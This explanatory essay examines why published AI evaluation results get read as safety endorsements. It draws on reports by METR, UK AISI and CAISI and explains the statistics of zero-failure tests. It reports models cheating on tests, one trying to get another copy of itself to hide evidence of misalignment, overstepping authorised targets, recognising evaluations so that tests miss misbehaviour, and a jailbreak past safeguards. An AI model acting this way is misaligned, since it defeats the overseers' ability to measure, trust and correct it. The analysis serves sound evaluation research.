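# How AI test results that certify nothing come to be treated as endorsements

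## What an AI evaluation report says and what certification would add

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, and the tester reports the result as an observation. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before a release. Some also give access to outside testers, chiefly a few nonprofit groups and the government institutes that Britain and the United States set up from 2023 onward. Testers look for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping with weapons or with breaking into computer networks, and for signs that a model might escape its developer's control. The outside testers usually warn that their results do not show that a model is safe. But a published test is often the only independent evidence that developers, buyers and governments have when they make decisions, so they can come to treat its result as an endorsement even though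 it certifies nothing.

Some of these reports are very short. On 9 June 2026 METR (2026), a US nonprofit that tests advanced models, published three paragraphs and a brief list on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed. On a more open-ended research task, though, it chose poor measures of success. The software tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR judged it "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information from the developer.

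A reader can conclude from METR's report that a competent outside group tested the model on hard problems and thinks one particular danger is unlikely. That is useful, but it does not show that Mythos 5 was fit for release. The tasks had nothing to do with biological weapons, and METR did not report on the safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, that stop the model from giving harmful help. Even the conclusion about research relies partly on the trend across earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic, because the tests alone were not conclusive.

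### The testers

METR, formerly ARC Evals, studies advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations provide most of its funding, and it says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of their models free of charge. METR lists 15 evaluation reports in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

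Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department and tests models before and after release. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but many of its published tests still carry the older initials. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security.

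### Tests, audits and certificates

"Evaluation" is the broadest term in use. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) lists four techniques under it: automated question sets, red-teaming, studies of how much more a model helps a would-be wrongdoer than a web search does, and tests of agents, which are models that plan and use software tools on their own. METR's 38 tasks test agents.

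In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. In an early exercise with the company Faculty AI, UK AISI found that basic prompting broke language models' safeguards immediately, while more elaborate attacks took a couple of hours.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes ran it on Kimi K3, a new model from the company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest openly downloadable model at such work. These scores rank the two models but don't make 32% a pass or a fail.

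When developers release a model, they report all these kinds of results in a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers biology, hacking and the automation of AI research, among other topics. The developer writes the card and decides what goes into its summary.

The remaining terms come from older trades, and people apply them rather loosely to AI. An audit is an examination against set criteria by someone with a right of access and a duty to report, as when an accounting firm examines a listed company's yearly accounts. An attestation is narrower. It is an auditor's signed opinion on claims that an organisation makes about itself. For example, a cloud company may describe its own security controls and pay an accountant for an opinion on the description. AI has at least one similar case. In March 2026, METR (2026)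 published a review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted version.

Certification is a formal statement that a product meets a stated standard, made by a body that takes responsibility for the statement. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates for new aircraft designs. Accreditation applies to the testers and certifiers themselves. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service checks whether a laboratory or certifying firm is competent, but not whether the products they assess are good, so an accredited laboratory may test a product and report that it is very poor.

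An endorsement is much looser than any of these. It is a statement, or merely an impression, that someone vouches for a product, such as a dental association's logo on a tube of toothpaste. Unlike a certificate, an endorsement can arise by accident, or at least customers can believe there was one, perhaps before the supposed endorser knows about it.

### What certification adds to a test

A test and a certificate can rest on the same measurement. Under US rules, the maker of an airliner with more than 44 seats must show that everyone in a full cabin can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half of the emergency exits. Anyone with a hangar and a stopwatch could run that test, but a certificate requires much more than timing the evacuation.

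Aircraft certification starts with a written standard that the manufacturer, its rivals and the public can all read. The standard sets the pass mark before the aircraft exists, so nobody can decide after a test that a 104-second evacuation is good enough. The FAA then issues the certificate in its own name and has to defend that decision in public if things go wrong. It keeps monitoring the design in service, and it can order repairs to every aircraft of the type or withdraw its approval. In June 1979, after a DC-10 crash in Chicago killed 273 people, the FAA suspended the type's certificate for about five weeks, and US airlines stopped flying it.

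Certification gives "passed" a known meaning and lets the public hold somebody accountable for the verdict. It doesn't guarantee that a product is safe, because the standard may be poor or the regulator may trust the manufacturer too much.

US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Their test is a fair case to compare with this list because it was far more thorough than the note on Mythos 5. The technical report runs to more than forty pages and covers biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the safeguards.

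The institutes had no outside standard to test against, so they chose the tests themselves. For biology, the American institute took questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice items, because it tests practical laboratory work rather than the textbook knowledge most benchmarks cover. That was a sensible reason, but another competent team could have chosen differently. UK AISI wrote in the same year that the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice".

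The evaluation also had no pass mark. Without software tools, the model fell well short of human experts in every biology category except reading tables, but with tools it beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Judging whether these results are reassuring or alarming would require a threshold set beforehand. The institutes compared the model with three others, but they had tuned their set-up to suit the two Claude models in the comparison, and they warned readers against using the results to choose between systems.

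The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release but issued no verdict of their own, so they had none to answer for. They planned fuller tests of models after deployment, as far as their agreements with the companies allowed. They also noted that they had tested a pre-release version and that an updated one might behave differently. If they had discovered something worrying in November, they could have published it, but they could not have withdrawn their approval because they had never granted any.

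The large AI developers have written policies that name dangerous levels of ability, and testers can compare a model with these levels as something like a standard or pass mark. In its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it did not believe the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That is about as close to a pass as an outside AI test comes. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and can rewrite it, and METR's opinion did not bind the company. By contrast, METR (2026) wrote three months later that its work on Claude Opus 5.5 "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies.

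Standards for the testers have also begun to appear. METR (2025) mentions one, AEF-1, that its staff contributed to. It covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Such a standard could one day support accreditation, but it would not define what a model has to do to pass.

### What the testers disclaim

The testers have mostly been frank about all this, though they do not all disclaim the same thing.

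Completeness is the easiest claim for an evaluator to disclaim. UK AISI called its evaluations "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety", and the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet offers "a partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time". METR went further about its earliest work, writing in the 2024 statement *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never saw the final version. A reader can accept such a disclaimer and still think that the tested part came out well, so the disclaimer alone does little to prevent a misreading.

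The government institutes also refuse to give a safety verdict. UK AISI wrote that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It had held this position from the start; the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) contains nearly the same words. The "Disclaimer" section of the joint report warns against reading the results as a sign that any system is "safe or appropriate for release". It adds that the comparison between models is "not intended as an endorsement of any system's capabilities".

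UK AISI described itself as "ultimately not responsible for release decisions" by the companies whose systems it tests, and it offered its feedback without any warranty of accuracy. METR went further in its 2024 statement, saying that there had been no "formal expectation it would inform deployment decisions", so the decision to release may never have depended on METR's findings.

METR has disowned the role of overseer at least twice. "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude," it wrote in 2024, explaining that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. It published the statement because "there has been some confusion about whether METR is an auditor". METR did not name the people who were confused, but the remark is first-hand evidence that a tester can be taken for an auditor without claiming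 to be one. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR similarly wrote that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability", since OpenAI could lawfully have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR nonetheless called the exercise an excellent step forward.

UK AISI wrote that it is not a regulator but does provide "a secondary check" and "a supplementary layer of oversight". It accepts this modest oversight role without judging whether a model is safe. METR declines to be called an overseer, but it will give a judgement on a narrow question. A reader who knows only that "the evaluators disclaim responsibility" could easily misunderstand either organisation's position.

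Where a disclaimer appears probably matters as much as its wording. The joint report has its disclaimer under a separate heading on the first page of the main text. METR put the warning about GPT-5.6 Sol in a footnote. UK AISI's fullest disclaimer is in a general policy statement, which someone reading a single test result may never open. The report on Mythos 5 contains careful hedges about the evidence but no statement about METR's role.

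### The route from report to decision

The developer is usually the first to restate a result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes METR's text on the model, with its sentence about not verifying thresholds. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic gives its own determination of the model's ability to speed up AI research and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may well be accurate, but it presents an observation as corroboration, without METR's caveat.

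Other people then retell the result, and their accounts can keep its qualifications. A month after METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the trade publication eWeek (2026) covered it under a headline that included the main technical caveat, that the model's score depended on how METR counted attempts at cheating.

Buyers, including the US government, want to know whether a model is good enough to pay for. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi. Agencies can use USAi to try out AI models.

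Governments also decide what may be released and on what terms. The centre now plays a part in the Trump administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported a White House official as saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to White House decision-making on AI.

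## How much a clean test result can show

Buyers and officials usually want to know whether a model has some dangerous ability, but a tester can tell them only whether a search found it. A clean result means that testers looked for the ability and did not find it, either because the model lacks it or because the test missed it. The result alone therefore does not establish that the ability is absent.

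A clean result can be some evidence that a problem is absent. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, repeats the old warning to biologists that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but also describes several methods for arguing that something is absent. In an equivalence test, for example, researchers decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter, then check whether their data rule out an effect that large. Testers of AI systems can do something similar. How much a clean result rules out depends on how many tests they ran and how likely each test was to reveal a problem if there was one.

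### Zero failures in a limited number of trials

Suppose that testers put n dangerous requests to a model and it refuses every one. Let p be the true rate at which the model complies. The chance of one refusal is 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high value of p makes such a clean run unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

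(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, a model used a million times would fail 10,000 times. The true number may be zero, but 300 trials are too few to rule out 10,000. The testers would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

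Surgeons faced this problem long before AI testers did. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No patient in any of the series lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%. A 12% bound corresponds to only about 25 patients. Eypasch thought it "premature or even irresponsible" to call an operation the method of choice based on a single study like these.

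The bound is a worst case, but readers can mistake it for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect that no trial patient suffered. Likewise, a team that runs 50 clean trials on a model will report a bound of 6%, while 5,000 clean trials on the same model would give 0.06%.

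OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. This is good evidence of improvement on that test, because a model with a true rate of 48% would have only about a 1-in-700 chance of getting through even ten independent trials without overstepping. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-6 Astra never oversteps, because finding no cases in 50 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and finding none in 1,000 trials with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

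All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. AI tests often meet neither condition. A thousand lightly reworded versions of three requests may amount to little more than three independent trials, for which the exact upper bound is 63%.

Testers also tend to try each request only a few times, although a model can give different answers to the same words. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave a model each prompt 100 times. About 5.5% of the answers were failures with the randomness setting at zero, and about 7.6% at the highest setting. If a failure has a 5.5% chance of appearing on each attempt, three attempts will miss it about 84% of the time. Broadwater's wider comparison used older and mostly small models, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but the arithmetic applies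 to any model whose answers vary.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to forecast the risk across many more queries. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a harmful answer, even if it had refused in the test. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but a few were much larger. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the largest ones rose along a nearly straight line as the number of queries grew, so the researchers fitted a line to the top ten and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time.

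Forecasting to within a factor of ten is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but it is a wide margin for a serious danger. When Jones and colleagues forecast the single worst query, their forecasts were too low about a third of the time. They tested the method on models that are now old, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method also assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did.

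### What a clean result does to the odds

Counting trials deals with only part of the problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends also asking how thorough a study's methods for detecting harm were. Doctors who never ask about headaches may record none among 10,000 patients.

The rule of three also leaves out whatever people knew before the test. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback compare the rule with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior probability and revise it using the data. They see most value in priors based on real information, partly because supposedly neutral ones can give conflicting results. After 300 clean trials, for example, two common neutral priors (the uniform and the Jeffreys) give average failure rates of 0.33% and 0.17%.

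Bayesian reasoning is especially useful when the question is whether a model has a dangerous capability at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts put the chance that a new model has the capability at 20%. A test detects the capability 60% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent.

Among 1,000 such models, 200 would have the dangerous capability. The test would detect it in 120 of them and miss it in 80. Of the 800 harmless models, the test would wrongly flag 40 and pass 760. That makes 840 clean results, 80 of them from dangerous models, so the chance of danger after a clean result is 80/840, or about 9.5%. A clean result therefore roughly halves the estimated risk, from 20%, which is useful, but few people would call a model with the remaining risk "cleared".

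How much a clean result lowers the chance that the model has the capability depends heavily on the test's detection rate. If the test caught the capability 90% of the time, a clean result would lower the chance to 2.6%. If it caught it only 20% of the time, the chance would still be about 17%, barely below where it started. Readers need the detection rate to interpret a clean result, but testers can't easily measure it because they would need models that they already know have the capability. The starting estimate also matters. A reader who started at 50% would be right to end at about 30% after a clean result from the original test.

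Selective reporting can undo much of the benefit. Suppose that three teams run this test independently and the developer shows readers only one result, chosen because it is clean. All three tests catch a dangerous model 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time, so about 157 of the 200 dangerous models get at least one clean result, as do practically all of the 800 harmless ones. The chance that a model with a clean reported result is dangerous is then 157/957, or about 16%.

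Readers who saw three clean results could have lowered the chance to about 1.8%, but with one clean result and two detections they should have raised it to about 94%. A reader who sees only one clean result cannot tell these cases apart without knowing how many tests there were and how the reported result was chosen.

Three published clean results are weaker evidence if the tests share a weakness. If all three teams use the same poor prompts, they will probably miss the same capability, and the chance will stay much closer to 9.5% than to 1.8%.

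### Differences between the test and real use

The 60% in the example applies to a test of the model that people will use, but testers often examine something slightly different. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a government institute tests one version of a model and the company builds another into products that billions of people use. This can happen without bad faith, because small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably or override its safety features.

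Some changes come from outside the company. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests new tests after a major update, when a developer adds tools such as web search, and when outsiders find better ways of getting a model to perform. In that last case, the old clean result may no longer hold even though the model has not changed.

Testers try to anticipate such discoveries through elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities. They improve the instructions, adjust the model's settings, train it further for the task, get round its safeguards, or give it software tools. If a result is clean only because the testers did this badly, it offers little lasting reassurance, since a determined criminal may do it better. Under its old name, UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated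 person could.

Testers also have limited time. UK AISI described three tiers of testing. The lightest uses automated tests and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting, while the deepest can take several weeks of expert work. To save effort, a deeper tier would follow only if a lighter one found something concerning or surprising. This is sensible, but a false clean result at the start can end the search. If the light tests catch a danger 60% of the time and the deep ones would catch 90% of what reaches them, the whole process catches only 54%. UK AISI recognised the problem and said it was an open question how far the lighter tests could replace the deeper ones.

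Testers' access to a model also limits what they can find. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, testers in 2024 could usually only send prompts to a model over the internet and could not inspect its training data. METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it the final version, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails), and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering.

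Having both versions is important because tests with and without safeguards measure different things. A clean result without safeguards suggests that the model lacks the ability. If the safeguards were on, they may have blocked an ability the model has, so the result applies only while the safeguards work. Safeguards may also explain part of the improvement in OpenAI's comparison of 48% with 0%, if GPT-6 Astra had its production safeguards on during the test.

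### GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores

Even with good access, a tester can fail to get a usable measurement. METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to complete many of its software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

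GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for this to work well. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

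METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. This gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR left the cheating attempts out, the estimate rose to 71 hours and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). When it counted those attempts as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. Choosing between them depends on how to treat cheating, and neither obvious answer is satisfactory. An attempt that involves cheating doesn't show whether the model can do the task, and finding the hidden answer may take considerable skill. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR's tasks are also too short for a model this capable. METR warns on its time horizons page that measurements above 16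 hours are unreliable, and two of the three estimates are far above that.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this mainly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may be reasonable, but a reader who assumes it came from the time-horizon test would trust that test too much.

### Models that recognise tests

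A model might also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguished tests from real use. They warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

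In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model several questions about where a transcript came from. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did best.

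These scores measure what models can notice when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, and they did not test whether models act on what they notice. The scores also depend partly on writing style. All the judging models tended to rate conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, and the identity of the model in the conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation.

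Testers could look for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" in a model's output, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that the model did not recognize the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models while the models read prompts. In every model, they found a layer where a simple linear measure could separate test prompts from real ones clearly better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test prompts contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal measure hardly predicted which answers did.

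Some testers have already judged their own results unreliable because the model seemed to recognise the tests. Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Willison (2025) quotes its explanation. The tests gave the model opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. The model often wrote that it recognised the tests, and because they were variants of only three core scenarios, Anthropic suspected that the model had recognised the rest without saying so. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

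It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker describes experiments in which researchers suppressed the internal signals that accompany this recognition, and the model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. We would expect this if the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test, though the speaker notes that questions about causality remain. Other experiments added or removed open models' written remarks about testing and found only small changes in behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't cover recognition that a model doesn't write down.

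In the earlier example, if models' ability to recognise the test cut its detection rate from 60% to 30%, the chance of danger after a clean result would rise from 9.5% to about 16%. The problem would be worse if the most dangerous models were also the best at recognising tests, because the test would then be most likely to miss them.

METR raised a similar worry in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and METR took some comfort from this because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something more serious. METR said it could become more concerned if future models show much less bad behaviour, since they may have learned to avoid detection. In its view, ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether a model behaves better or has learned to hide its misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

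Incidents can also change a developer's view of a model after much testing. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

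A benchmark score can be accurate and repeatable and still mislead, because the benchmark measures something other than what people think it measures. Psychologists call the match between a test and the quality it is supposed to measure "construct validity". A test of honesty that scores factual answers, for example, may measure knowledge instead. A model that learns more facts will then score higher without becoming more honest.

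METR's time horizon is a good example because its name is easy to misread. METR explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for eight hours or do a professional's daily job. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they resemble work for a new freelancer more than work for an experienced employee. Models did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

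The 50% is an average across tasks, so a model doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each task of the stated length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wanted to give GPT-5 a particular two-hour job would have learned little from the average.

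Nobody can safely test a dangerous ability directly, so testers use proxies, such as questions about laboratory methods in place of an attempt to make a weapon. UK AISI wrote that such proxies need careful validation with experts in the field, and that nobody should make strong claims based on automated tests alone. It had also found that a model's performance could differ greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area does not show that the model would be little help to a hacker in another.

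The choice of question can greatly change a test's result. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 judged transcripts from two well-known benchmarks of practical work. It classified at most 5% of them as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. Both questions were meant to measure evaluation awareness, so a benchmark that used only one of them would have shown either very low or very high awareness, depending on the question.

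As the Ada Lovelace Institute noted, developers can also weaken a benchmark's validity by training a model on the material the benchmark uses, because the score will then partly reflect memory. The institute's broader objection is that safety depends on where and how people use a system. Drug regulators have a fairly good idea of who will take a medicine and for what, so they can weigh its benefits against its risks for those patients. But a company that builds an app on a general-purpose model may use it in a setting that the benchmark's designers never considered.

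## How developers choose, negotiate and quote outside tests

A clean result shows more when the testers looked thoroughly and readers can also see the unfavorable results. The model's developer has a large influence on both. It usually picks the outside tester, decides what the tester may use and for how long, reads the report before publication, and chooses which parts to repeat to customers. Even if everyone acts honestly, the public can end up with a more favorable account than the tester would have written alone.

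### Choosing the tester

Developers choose outside testers much as they choose consultants. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used METR to help judge whether the model could automate AI research. UK AISI tested whether it would sabotage safety research and how easily overseers could monitor it. Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, looked for strategic deception and "sandbagging" (deliberately performing poorly on a test). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarizes all three groups' work.

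These choices were sensible, but different ones would have given the public different information. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models in its comparison. UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage when it left Sol to work unprompted, but it saw attempts to cheat in 12% of samples in its hacking tests. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert in the institute's systems. If OpenAI had invited only Apollo, readers of the card would probably have been more reassured.

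METR refuses money from AI companies and cannot take donations from the staff of frontier developers. Its donors include foundations, individuals and UK AISI, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, with larger, well-established industries as the model.

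Apollo has a point, because donors are unlikely to fund thorough tests of every important model, and a field that relies on donations will stay small. METR's policy removes one obvious reason for a tester to please a developer. But under both policies the developer still decides whether to invite the tester, and whether to invite it back.

### Access, time and secrecy

Once a developer has chosen a tester, it decides what to share. Some developers have shared a lot. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards). The institutes tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports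 that government researchers also received non-public configurations and internal security information, and that Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings.

This kind of access allows much better testing than sending prompts over the internet does. It also makes the tester something of a collaborator. A team that has spent months helping to repair a safeguard knows it better than anyone else outside the company, but it is also a less detached judge of the result.

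The access a developer grants also limits the comparisons a tester can make. OpenAI let UK AISI read Sol's full chain of thought, but not GPT-5.5's or GPT-5.4's. The institute could therefore see Sol reasoning about sabotage or cheating where it might have missed the same reasoning in the older models. OpenAI warns readers about this in its card.

Sometimes the developer supplies evidence as well as access. For the evaluation of Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the model, updated answers to a questionnaire about risk, and the benchmark scores that METR used in its conclusion. Such material can be accurate and useful, but the tester cannot easily tell what is missing.

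Time before a release is probably the scarcest thing a developer can offer outside testers. Testing after the release can't fully replace it because, as Ticong points out, in the weeks before a launch the company can still change the safeguards before anyone uses the model. A tester who finds a flaw a month after the release may be just as right, but customers will already have had the model all that time.

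Most of this happens in secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it only by codename. They don't tell colleagues who developed it or when the evaluation takes place.

Developers would be unlikely to share unreleased models without such rules. But the rules also prevent outsiders from counting the evaluations that a developer began, postponed or dropped. Without that count, readers cannot tell whether a published clean result is the only result or the best of several, which can make a large difference, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Nothing suggests that METR has hidden a bad result, but an outsider would have trouble finding out if any tester had.

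### Reviewing the text

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note on independence. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team required "review and approval" of the text. A lawyer might reasonably check a draft for trade secrets, but it is less clear why that check needs communications staff, whose job includes looking after the company's image.

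METR explains the terms in a footnote. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property but would not interfere with conclusions about safety. METR could publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on information still private.

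That right covered some of the most interesting parts of the report. METR could measure Sol's performance on software tasks itself, but for the model's behaviour inside OpenAI it relied on incidents the company had shared, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI could probably have stopped METR from publishing conclusions based on those incidents, but it allowed them even though they were unflattering.

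METR says that it did not change any conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and made no other changes that it considered problematic. There is no good reason to doubt this, since METR volunteered the information about OpenAI's legal rights, which most readers would never have discovered, and its reputation would suffer badly if the assurance proved false.

But the assurance covers only changes made after OpenAI saw the draft, and an author who expects a company's communications team to read a sentence may soften it beforehand without quite noticing. The report's main conclusion also suited OpenAI. METR judged that Sol fell short of the company's "Critical" threshold, which OpenAI had little reason to block. The agreement would be harder to keep if METR concluded from private evidence that a model was too dangerous to release. If OpenAI then blocked that conclusion, the public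 might never hear of it.

METR tried somewhat different terms for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review private evidence about the risk that AI agents would intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. METR wrote a private report for each participant. The companies then approved which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the public report.

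This is an improvement because a company that controls only the evidence cannot delete a conclusion it dislikes, though it can still weaken one. If METR concluded that a company's monitoring was poor and the company withheld the incident that showed this, METR could publish its judgement, but readers would have to take it on trust. When a finding is contested, that may help the company almost as much as deleting it would.

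### Deciding what to quote

A developer can also skip the tester's report and tell the public what the tester thinks. Anthropic did this on 30 June 2026, when it announced that it would restore Claude Fable 5, which it had suspended after the US government placed export controls on the model. Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

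In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It adds that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic cites no CAISI report for this, and CAISI does not appear to have published such a finding. Anthropic may well have described the researchers' opinion accurately, but readers cannot tell how many researchers held it, which attacks they tried, how long they spent or what reservations they had. The word "agree" also leaves it unclear whether "extraordinarily strong" was the researchers' own phrase or one that Anthropic put to them. Most readers will probably assume that the researchers were speaking for CAISI, but that is unclear too.

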